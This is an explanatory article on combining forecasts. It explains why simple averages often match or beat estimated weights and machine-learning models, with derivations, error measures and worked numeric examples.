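# Simple averages of forecasts compared with machine-learning forecasters, and where machine learning helps

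## What is being compared: simple methods, averages and machine learning

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. For example, a retailer may have three formulas that each predict next month's sales, or a central bank may survey forty economists about next year's inflation. The combined forecast is usually a weighted sum of the $N$ individual forecasts, $w_1\hat y_1+\dots+w_N\hat y_N$, with weights that add up to one. The simple average sets every weight to $1/N$. It averages the forecasts rather than the past values of the series, and it does not require a record of how accurate each forecaster has been.

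People often confuse two claims about the simple average. The first is that forecasts combined with equal weights are at least as accurate as forecasts combined with weights estimated from past errors. The second is that an average of a few simple forecasting methods is more accurate than a machine-learning model. A researcher tests the first claim by changing only the weights on a fixed set of forecasts, and the second by replacing the whole set of methods with a different kind of model.

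Bates and Granger introduced optimal combination weights in 1969. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), these weights have performed poorly in applications. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that most explanations centre on estimation error, the accuracy lost by learning weights from limited data. The claim that machine learning does not beat simple averages owes much of its credibility to M4, a 2018 competition on 100,000 series. The pure machine-learning entries there failed to beat a benchmark average of three simple methods (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, 2020).

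A machine-learning forecaster can lead a benchmark even when equal weights perform nearly as well as learned ones. *The Simulacrum* (2026) presents a neural network that combines forecasts and outperforms the best models in the benchmark for the Monash archive, a public collection of time-series datasets. Against an equal-weight average of two other neural forecasters, the same network won only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

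### Series, forecasts and tests

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity demand. The forecast origin is the last observation available to the forecaster, and the horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the time being forecast. The M4 competition required forecasts up to 6 steps ahead for yearly series, 18 for monthly and 48 for hourly.

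A point forecast is a single number, while a probability forecast describes the range of possible outcomes, often through quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. Some models produce both kinds of forecast. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, returns nine quantiles for each future step and uses the middle one as its point forecast (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026, *Foundation or Formula*).

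Accuracy on the data used for fitting is a poor guide to forecast accuracy, because a flexible enough model can reproduce any history. *Operational Research* (2023) gives the main rule of forecast evaluation as measuring performance on data that was not used to fit the model. The tester holds out the end of each series, fits the model on the rest and compares its forecasts with the held-out values. A fixed-origin test does this once, while a rolling-origin test moves the origin forward and repeats the process, so that the result depends less on one unusual Christmas or recession. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that information about the held-out period can leak into training indirectly, for instance when someone smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it.

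### Three kinds of exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods that give the most recent observation the largest weight and shrink the weights geometrically into the past. The simple version tracks one number, the level $\ell_t$, and uses it as the forecast for every horizon $h$:

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1},\qquad \hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t .$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.3$, the latest observation has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the next 0.147, and so on. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* rearranges the formula as $\ell_t=\ell_{t-1}+\alpha(y_t-\ell_{t-1})$, so the level moves by a fixed share of the latest error.

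A flat forecast lags behind a growing series, so in 1957 Holt added a trend $b_t$, with its own smoothing parameter $\beta$:

$$\ell_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}),\quad b_t=\beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})+(1-\beta)b_{t-1},\quad \hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+h\,b_t .$$

Holt's forecasts rise or fall by the same amount at every step, indefinitely. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, observed that straight-line trends typically overshoot at long horizons, and introduced a damping parameter $\phi$ between 0 and 1:

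$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_t ,$$

with $\phi b_{t-1}$ in place of $b_{t-1}$ in the two updating equations. Each further step adds a smaller increment, and the forecast levels off at $\ell_t+\phi b_t/(1-\phi)$. Setting $\phi=1$ gives back Holt's method, and $\phi=0$ gives simple smoothing. According to *7.2 Trend methods*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, forecasters usually keep $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.98. On 1,001 series Gardner and McKenzie found little difference one step ahead, where the average percentage error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without. At 18 steps the figures were 21.7% and 24.8%.

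Suppose the old level is 100, the new observation is 110 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The new level is $0.3\times110+0.7\times100=103$. Suppose also that the current trend is 2 per step and the damping parameter is 0.9. Three steps ahead, simple smoothing gives 103, Holt's method gives $103+3\times2=109$, and damped smoothing gives $103+(0.9+0.81+0.729)\times2$, or about 107.9. The average of the three forecasts is about 106.6.

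| Horizon | Simple | Holt | Damped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 103 | 105 | 104.8 | 104.3 |
| 3 steps | 103 | 109 | 107.9 | 106.6 |
| 18 steps | 103 | 139 | 118.3 | 120.1 |

The example gives all three methods the same level so that they differ only in how they treat trend. In real use, Holt's update would first add the old trend to the old level (with an old trend of 2, the new level would be 104.4), and each method would have its own fitted parameters. At 18 steps ahead, the highest and lowest forecasts are 36 units apart, and the average in effect assumes that the trend will continue, but not in full.

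This average, applied to seasonally adjusted data, is the M4 benchmark known as Comb. The code in *R/benchmarks.R*, adapted from the competition's own, tests whether the series has a seasonal pattern and, if so, divides that pattern out. It then fits the three smoothing methods, multiplies the seasonal pattern back into each forecast and averages the results. A series with fewer than three full seasonal cycles gets no adjustment.

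### The other methods

The naive forecast repeats the last observation at every horizon. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so next July's forecast is last July's figure. Both are hard to beat on some data. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if a series is a random walk, meaning that each change is pure noise, the naive forecast is the best possible one and any apparent improvement on it is luck.

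ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts a series from a few recent values and forecast errors. When the values drift, it works on the changes between them instead. Automatic versions select how many past values and errors to include by balancing fit against the number of parameters. ARIMA overlaps with exponential smoothing, and Gardner and McKenzie list an ARIMA equivalent for each smoothing method above.

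Boosted trees are the machine-learning method closest to a set of rules. A decision tree splits past cases by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether last week's sales exceeded 20 units, and predicts one value for each group. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting part of the earlier trees' error. The inputs can include explanatory variables such as prices, promotions and holidays.

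A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on past data. The network can represent far more complicated relations than a smoothing formula can, but it has far more parameters to learn. TimesFM-3 has about 330 million parameters, while simple exponential smoothing has one smoothing parameter and a starting level.

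Flexible models still need prepared data. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing on a steadily rising series, because models trained on the raw values are poor at predicting outside the range of their training data. Any method can easily fix this by forecasting changes instead of levels, as ARIMA does. If only ARIMA uses this step in a comparison with a neural network, the result mostly reflects the difference in preparation.

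### One model per series, or one model for all

A local model has parameters fitted to a single series, so a company with 10,000 products needs 10,000 local models. A global model has one set of parameters fitted to all the series together. It forecasts each product from that product's own recent history, using the same parameters for every product.

Simple exponential smoothing is normally local, meaning that it is fitted separately to each series. For the 48,000 monthly series in M4, that requires 48,000 smoothing parameters and 48,000 starting levels, whereas a global network with 10,000 weights has the same 10,000 however many series it covers. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) shows formally that the complexity of the local approach grows with the number of series, while that of the global approach does not. This leaves room to make a global model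 much more complex. The paper also proves, without assuming that the series resemble one another, that local and global methods can produce the same forecasts.

Whether a method is local or global is separate from whether it is statistical or machine learning. A linear regression on past values can be global, and a neural network fitted to one series is local. Some methods are both local and global. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winning M4 entry, which fitted smoothing parameters for each series together with network weights shared across many. When a global neural network beats local exponential smoothing, the methods differ in both respects, so the result alone does not show how much of the improvement came from the network and how much from pooling the data.

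### Measures of error

An error of 50 units is large for a village shop but trivial for a national chain, so comparing forecasts across many series requires error measures that have no units. Four such measures are common in the literature. In the formulas, $n$ is the number of observations in the training data, $h$ now stands for the length of the whole test period, and $m$ is the length of the seasonal cycle (12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly data, and 1 where the tester assumes no seasonality).

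Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac1{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

MASE divides the average size of the forecast error by the average error that the seasonal naive method would have made within the training data. A MASE of 0.8 therefore means errors 20% smaller than the naive method's errors in the training data, not in the test period. The test period can be harder or easier to forecast, so the naive method's own MASE is often not 1. The denominator is also unreliable when the history is short. In one of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulated seasonal processes, it varied by about 33% from sample to sample with two years of monthly data, and by 9% with 200 months.

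The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\frac{2|y_t-\hat y_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}.$$

An sMAPE of 10 means roughly "10% off". Despite the "symmetric" in its name, the measure favours forecasts that are too high. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) drops sMAPE for this reason, and because minimising it can reward degenerate forecasts.

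M4 ranked its entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), which sets both measures against a reference method called Naive2, the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right).$$

The organisers averaged each measure over all the series before dividing by Naive2's average. An OWA of 0.9 means errors were about 10% smaller than Naive2's, averaged across the two measures.

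The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) has the same structure as MASE, with squares in place of absolute values:

$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac1{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-m})^2}}.$$

Again, a value below 1 means the errors were smaller than the historical yardstick, but one error of 10 now counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 within the same series. M5, a later competition on retail sales, set $m=1$ and ranked entries by a weighted average of RMSSE over 42,840 series, ranging from single products to total sales (*The Nixtlaverse*, 2026).

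### Why the choice of measure changes the best forecast

M5 used squared errors because many of its products sell nothing on most days. If a product sells 0 units on seven days in ten and 5 units on the other three, its median daily sales are 0 and its mean is 1.5. Forecasting 0 every day gives an average absolute error of 1.5, while forecasting 1.5 gives 2.1, so absolute error favours the forecast of 0. Squared error favours the forecast of 1.5, which averages 5.25 against 7.5 for the forecast of 0. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) gives this tendency to favour zero forecasts as the reason to avoid MASE, which uses absolute errors, on series with many zeros.

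Raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it. Total absolute error is therefore smallest when half the outcomes lie on each side of the forecast, which is the median. With squared error, the same small increase changes each outcome's error in proportion to its distance from the forecast, and these changes cancel at the mean. The pinball loss extends the argument for the median to other quantiles. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short, so the total is smallest when nine in ten outcomes fall below the forecast. For the 50% quantile, the two weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error.

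The ranking of methods can depend on the error measure on ordinary data too. *7.2 Trend methods* compares one-step forecasts of the number of sheep in Asia. Holt's method has a lower mean squared error than simple smoothing (173 against 178) but a higher mean absolute error (8.80 against 8.53). Damped smoothing has the lowest error on both measures, at 163 and 8.02.

The same mechanism can bias comparisons between simple methods and machine learning, because a neural network can be trained directly on the measure used to score the forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers in which every method is scored by absolute error, but only the proposed model was trained on it and all the competitors were trained on squared error. The proposed model then estimates the median while the competitors estimate the mean, so on skewed data it can win without having learned anything more about the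 series.

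## Why an average has a smaller error than its typical member

Suppose one method forecasts sales of 90, another forecasts 120, and actual sales are 100. The squared errors are 100 and 400, with a mean of 250. The average forecast is 105, and its squared error is 25. The difference of 225 is the spread of the two forecasts around their average, since each lies 15 units from 105 and 15 squared is 225.

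The same subtraction works for any set of forecasts. Let $\bar y$ be the simple average of $N$ forecasts $\hat y_i$, and $y$ the outcome. Each member's error is its distance from the average plus the average's own error:

$$\hat y_i-y=(\hat y_i-\bar y)+(\bar y-y).$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, $2(\hat y_i-\bar y)(\bar y-y)$. The members' distances from the average sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel across the members. Taking means and rearranging gives

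$$(\bar y-y)^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\hat y_i-y)^2-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\hat y_i-\bar y)^2 .$$

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for neural networks and noted that it applies to any method. The spread cannot be negative, so the average's squared error never exceeds the mean squared error of its members. The two are equal only when all the forecasts are identical.

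This guarantee concerns the mean of the members' errors, so the average forecast can still do worse than most members. If three methods forecast 100, 100 and 130 and the outcome is 100, the average of 110 is worse than two of the three. Its squared error of 100 is still below the members' mean of 300, which comes entirely from the forecast of 130.

Forecasters can calculate the spread before they know the outcome. If two forecasts are 90 and 120, the average of their squared errors will be at least 225 whatever the outcome. A small spread does not guarantee small errors, because forecasts can be close together and all wrong.

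Since the identity subtracts the spread from the members' mean error, more disagreement improves an average only if it adds more to the spread than to that mean error. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase disagreement among five identical networks, using 200 training examples. They withheld different examples from each network, which also gave each one less to learn from. Withholding 40 examples per network left the average's error the same as withholding none, and in other set-ups the error rose or fell.

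### Bracketing and the choice of error measure

Suppose the forecasts are 110 and 120, with the outcome still 100. The individual errors are again 10 and 20, but both forecasts are too high. Their average, 115, has an absolute error of 15, the same as the mean of the individual errors. With forecasts of 90 and 120, the average's absolute error was 5.

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call it bracketing when two estimates fall on different sides of the truth. Under absolute error, averaging two forecasts improves on their mean error only when they bracket the outcome, and otherwise it makes no difference. Under squared error, averaging helps somewhat even without bracketing (225 against 250 in the example above), because squaring gives the larger miss more weight. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, people often wrongly expected the average of two estimates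 to be no more accurate than a typical judge. They made this mistake less often when bracketing was frequent or easy to see.

Forecasts bracket the outcome less often when their errors are correlated. For two unbiased forecasts with normally distributed errors and correlation $r$, the probability of bracketing is $\arccos(r)/\pi$, which is 50% for uncorrelated errors, 33% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 20% at 0.8. The review *Forecast combinations* describes bracketing as rare in practice because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

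Squared and absolute error are both convex, so the loss at the midpoint between two errors is never more than the mean of the two losses. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves that adding members who are expected to perform equally well always lowers an ensemble's average loss if and only if the loss is convex. With other losses, good ensembles tend to improve as they grow and bad ones tend to get worse. For example, the majority of three independent voters is right 65% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

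*The Error of Crowds* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a non-convex loss to argue against the idea that the identity gives people a reason to move their opinions towards the group's. Suppose the penalty is the square root of the error, and two students have guessed too high, by 4 and by 16. Their penalties are 2 and 4, which average 3. The average guess is too high by 10 and has a penalty of about 3.2, so the students would do better on average by keeping their own guesses. One commenter replied that a group should average its probability distributions and then choose the best action for whatever penalty applies. Yudkowsky accepted this as a defence of deferring to the group, but not of the argument from squared error.

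The objection does not affect forecasts scored by squared or absolute error. Yudkowsky is right, however, that the identity is algebra and would hold even for meaningless numbers. *Interpreting Point Predictions* (Manski, 2016) also explains algebraically the common finding that combined predictions beat individual ones. A study showing that an average's error was smaller than the mean error of its members has therefore only confirmed the arithmetic. The size of the gain, and whether the average also beats its best member, depend on the forecasts.

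### Correlation limits the gain

Assume that $N$ forecasts are unbiased, that their errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of the average's error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $N^2$. There are $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, so the result is

$$\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2}{N^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

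With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts give $0.8+0.2/5=0.84$ of the single-forecast variance. No number of forecasts brings it below 0.8.

| Correlation of errors | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 20 forecasts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

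When $r$ is positive, one can split each error into a shared part with variance $r\sigma^2$ and a private part with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging divides the variance of the private part by $N$ and leaves the shared part unchanged. The table gives variances, and the typical size of an error falls by a smaller percentage than its variance. For example, a variance ratio of 0.84 means errors are about 8% smaller.

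Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimated these correlations from US Survey of Professional Forecasters data for 1968 to 2023. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the correlation was about 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. Averaging five forecasters cut the squared error to 84% of a single forecaster's for growth and 66% for inflation. Averaging fifteen cut it only a little further, to about 82% and 61%. Diebold and colleagues attribute the larger gain for inflation to greater differences between the forecasters. Simple autoregressive models are hard to beat for growth, while economists have reason to consider a wider range of models for inflation.

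Real forecasters differ in accuracy, but the formula needs little change. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (Käso, 2020) shows that the variance of the average's error is $1/N$ times the members' average variance plus $(N-1)/N$ times their average covariance. With ten forecasts, the average covariance has 90% of the weight.

By the same formula, an average of $N$ forecasts whose errors have correlation $r$ is as accurate as an average of $N/(1+(N-1)r)$ independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1.25. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also describes dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

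### The best member, and insurance against a bad choice

Whether an average is more accurate than its best member depends on how much less accurate the other members are. The average of two unbiased forecasts beats the better one when $s^2+2rs<3$, where $s$ is the ratio of their error standard deviations (larger over smaller) and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average is better as long as the weaker forecast's error standard deviation is no more than about 73% larger than the other's. At a correlation of 0.8, that limit falls to about 11%.

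Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, assume that every other model's error is the best model's error plus unrelated noise, so no combination can beat the best model because the others only add noise. Even then, the average can look better in a short test. In their simulations, the average of two simple forecasts beat the true model in more than 40% of five-period tests.

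Nobody knows beforehand which member will be best. Under squared or absolute error, the simple average's error is never larger than the expected error of a member picked at random. Averaging protects against choosing the worst member but gives up the chance of choosing a perfect one. In the earlier smoothing example, simple smoothing forecast 103 at 18 steps ahead, Holt's method 139 and the average of the three methods 120.1. If the trend continues and the outcome is 139, simple smoothing misses by 36 and the average by about 19. If the trend stops and the outcome is 103, simple smoothing is exactly right and the average misses by about 17.

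Averaging protects against choosing a poor method, so it is more valuable when the forecaster cannot choose well. Hibon and Evgeniou (2005), in *To combine or not to combine*, found that on 3,003 series the best individual forecasts were as accurate as the best combinations, but they identified the best ones using errors from the test period, which a forecaster doesn't have when choosing. Makridakis and Winkler (1983), in *Averages of Forecasts*, found that averages of more methods were more accurate, and that their accuracy depended less on which methods were included.

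A combined forecast can beat most of its members without beating all of them. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (2023) evaluated forecasts for 32 countries. For deaths, the median of the submitted forecasts beat at least three quarters of the models in 30 countries, but beat every model in only 8. For cases, the corresponding figures were 22 and 3.

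### Mean, trimmed mean or median

Suppose five models forecast 96, 99, 101, 104 and 1,000, the last because of a data error, and the outcome is 100. The mean is 280. Its error of 180 is still below the members' mean absolute error of 182, as guaranteed, but the forecast is useless. The median is 101. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, gives 101.3. A winsorized mean replaces each extreme with the nearest remaining forecast and gives 101.4.

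The median does not have the same guarantee as the mean. If the forecasts are 100, 100 and 130 and the outcome is 130, the median misses by 30 while the members miss by 20 on average. But the median is always at least as accurate as half the members, because at least half of them are either equal to the median or farther from the outcome in the same direction. Manski (2010), in *When Consensus Choice Dominates Individualism*, gives versions of the argument for averaging that cover both the mean and the median.

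The median also makes less use of well-behaved forecasts than the mean does. For five forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors, the median's error variance is about 43% higher than the mean's. But this penalty applies only to the part of each error that forecasters don't share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the median of five forecasts has about 0.86 of a single forecast's error variance, against 0.84 for the mean. When forecasters share most of their errors, the median therefore protects against a failing member with only a small increase in error variance.

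Studies disagree about whether the mean or the median is more accurate. *Forecast combinations* cites one comparison that found no significant difference, one that favoured the mean and two that favoured the median. One of the two that favoured the median was Francis Galton's study of 787 guesses of an ox's weight, in which the median was within nine pounds of the true weight. Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found trimmed and winsorized means slightly more accurate than the plain mean.

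The difference between the mean and the median can be much larger when some models fail badly. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, combined forecasts of US deaths from 60 models by taking the mean or median of each interval endpoint separately. The median's score was 7% better than the mean's for weekly deaths and 43% better for cumulative deaths. In their earlier study of cumulative deaths, which covered 40 weeks up to January 2021, the mean had generally performed better. In the later data, every method except the median improved when restricted to compartmental models, which divide the population into groups such as susceptible and infected. The median did not improve because it had already limited the effect of outlying forecasts.

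### What averaging cannot repair

If all the forecasts are 10 units too high, so is their average. Adding 10 to every forecast leaves the spread unchanged, so the amount the identity subtracts doesn't change either. Biases in opposite directions do cancel. The three smoothing methods in the Comb benchmark use the same seasonal adjustment, so if that adjustment puts December too low, all three December forecasts are too low, and so is Comb's.

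Forecasters who lack the same information also make shared errors, even if they have no lasting bias. If no economist foresees an oil shock, the forecasts all miss in the same direction that year, and perhaps in the other direction the next. This is the shared part of the error in the correlation formula, and surveying more economists with the same information does not reduce it.

An average can also fail to use information that its members have. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) criticises means for this, since a mean always lies between the lowest and highest forecast. Suppose sales are normally 100, and two analysts each know of a different new contract worth 10. Both forecast 110, so their average is also 110, but someone who knew of both contracts would forecast 120.

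Near-copies of a forecast add little information and can make the average less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a million identical networks contain no more information than one. Copies also give one model more weight, even though each forecast in the average still counts equally. Adding three more copies of the 120 forecast to the opening example gives that model 80% of the total weight, which moves the average from 105 to 114 and raises its squared error from 25 to 196.

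A forecaster can therefore often combine fewer methods with little loss of accuracy. In *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020) started with the nine methods in the best combination in M4 and removed those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors. A simple, robust combination of the remaining methods was almost as accurate as the original.

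## Why equal weights often beat estimated weights

A simple average gives every forecaster the same weight, regardless of their record. In 1969 Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error, given the variances of the individual forecasts' errors and the correlations between them. If those variances and correlations are known, the optimal weights can never do worse than equal weights, since equal weights are among the options. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors. Elliott and Liao point out in *Combining Forecasts* (2025) that even in Bates and Granger's own paper, weights estimated this way often lost to the simple average.

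Clemen's 1989 review, quoted in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015), asked why the simple average works so well and under what conditions other methods work better. *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) tested combinations on quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, worse than a benchmark that used only past growth, but combinations often beat that benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, adjusted least to each forecast's recent performance, which Stock and Watson noted is difficult to explain if the environment is stable.

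### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and their errors have correlation $r$. With weight $w$ on the first forecast and $1-w$ on the second, the variance of the combined error is

$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\,r\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the optimal weight:

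$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The denominator, $D$ for short, is the variance of the difference between the two errors. Since $V(w)$ is quadratic, it can also be written as

$$V(w)=V(w^*)+D\,(w-w^*)^2 ,$$

so the penalty for a wrong weight grows with the square of the mistake.

If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.21, the weaker forecast's typical error is 10% larger than the better one's. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, their covariance is $0.8\times1\times1.1=0.88$. The optimal weight on the better forecast is then $(1.21-0.88)/(1+1.21-1.76)=0.33/0.45$, or about 0.73, which gives a variance of 0.968. Equal weights give 0.9925, and the better forecast alone gives 1. Optimal weights therefore reduce the variance by about 2.5% compared with equal weights, although the better forecast has almost three times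 the weight of the other.

The optimal weights can also fall below 0 or above 1. This happens when the correlation is higher than the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.91 in the example. At a correlation of 0.95, the optimal weights are 1.375 and −0.375. The weaker forecast's error is then roughly an exaggerated copy of the better one's, so subtracting part of the weaker forecast cancels some of the error they share.

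### What it costs to estimate the weight

Forecasters usually estimate the weight by regressing the second forecast's past errors on the difference between the two forecasts' errors, $e_2-e_1$, because the combined error is $e_2-w(e_2-e_1)$. With $T$ past observations, the estimated weight has a variance of about $V(w^*)/(TD)$. Multiplying by $D$, as in the penalty formula, gives an expected penalty of $V(w^*)/T$. This penalty does not depend on how similar the forecasts are, because similarity makes the best weights harder to estimate but also makes errors in the weights less harmful.

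Combining $m$ forecasts means estimating $m-1$ free weights, which raises the error variance by about $(m-1)/T$ of the optimal variance. For the two forecasts above, this increase cancels the 2.5% gain from optimal weighting when $T$ is about 40, or ten years of quarterly data. The standard error of the estimated weight is then about 0.23, the same as the distance from the optimal weight of 0.73 to the equal weight of 0.5. About one estimate in three would fall below 0.5 or above 0.97. With ten forecasts and the same 40 observations, the increase in variance is 22.5%.

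Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a finite sample. This is clearest when equal weights are optimal, because estimating the weights can then only add noise. Smith and Wallis supported the explanation with simulations and by re-examining a study by Stock and Watson. They judged the simple average's advantage in that study too small to matter in practice.

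They also recommended ignoring the correlations between errors when estimating weights. Each forecast then gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its past mean squared error. In the example, the better forecast's weight would be $1.21/2.21$, or 0.55. This is not the optimal weight, but it is much easier to estimate. The table gives approximate expected variances for the three approaches, assuming normally distributed errors and a stable relation between the forecasts.

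| Past observations | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 1.016 |
| 40 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| 60 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| 200 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.973 |

With 20 observations, a combination that uses estimated optimal weights is less accurate than the better forecast alone. It needs about 60 observations to match one that uses inverse-error weights.

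### Random weights add variance and can add bias

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, objected that the standard derivation treats weights as fixed numbers. Estimated weights are random, and they usually come from the same data as the forecasts. If the weight and the two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$ are jointly normal, the variance of the combination is the fixed-weight variance at the average weight, plus

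$$\operatorname{var}(w)\operatorname{var}(y_1-y_2)+\operatorname{cov}(w,\,y_1-y_2)^2 .$$

The combination is also biased by $\operatorname{cov}(w,\,y_1-y_2)$, even if both forecasts are unbiased. Suppose the true value is 100. Half the time the first forecast is 102, the second is 98, and the first gets a weight of 0.6. The other half of the time the forecasts swap values and the first gets a weight of 0.4. Each forecast averages 100, but the combination is 100.4 every time, because the higher forecast always gets the larger weight.

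Claeskens and colleagues measured these effects in a million simulated samples, each with 30 observations for estimating the weight. They combined two forecasts, one based on the latest value of the series and the other on the value before it. When the two were about equally accurate, estimated optimal weights had an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights, close to the increase of $1/30$ that the formula predicts. Inverse-error weights hardly raised the error variance in most of these cases. The squared bias was negligible throughout, so nearly all the loss of accuracy in this experiment came from the added variance.

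Estimated weights beat equal weights when one forecast was clearly better. In the case that favoured them most, the error variance was 2.71 with equal weights, 2.28 with estimated optimal weights and 2.32 with inverse-error weights. The optimal weight was so far from one half that even a noisy estimate of it improved on equal weights.

### Weights that go out of date

The cost formula assumes that the best weights stay the same. Suppose instead that the two forecasts in the worked example swap variances, so that the one with a variance of 1 now has 1.21. A forecaster who had learned the old weight of 0.73 perfectly would now have a combined variance of 1.066, about 7% higher than with equal weights. The old weight is now twice as far from the optimum as equal weights are, so it raises the variance above the minimum by four times as much. Compared with equal weights, the loss after a swap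 is therefore three times the gain before it, and the learned weight beats equal weights on average only if the ranking holds more than three times in four.

Estimating weights from only recent data reduces the influence of outdated information but leaves fewer observations. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose dynamics changed at observations 50 and 100, and combined six autoregressive forecasts. They tested regression weights, inverse-error weights and AFTER, an algorithm that moves weight towards the forecasts with the best records. Using the whole history, all three methods were worse than the simple average, by 0.5% to 4.7%. Using only the last 20 observations, inverse-error weights were 2% better than the average and AFTER was 5% better, but regression was 64% worse because it had too many weights to estimate from so little data.

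Sudden shifts also weaken the case for discarding a forecast that currently adds nothing. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) shows that such a forecast can become the best one after a shift, so averaging all the competing forecasts can be sensible.

Error from estimating the weights may not explain every example. Clements and Vasnev (2021), in *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model*, studied a standard model of stock-market volatility that combines the previous day's volatility with the averages for the previous week and month. Replacing the regression weights with a simple average greatly improved forecasts for the Dow Jones index at all horizons. Daily data usually provide thousands of observations for estimating the model's few weights, so the added error of $(m-1)/T$ should be tiny. Relationships that change over time or a few extreme days are more likely causes.

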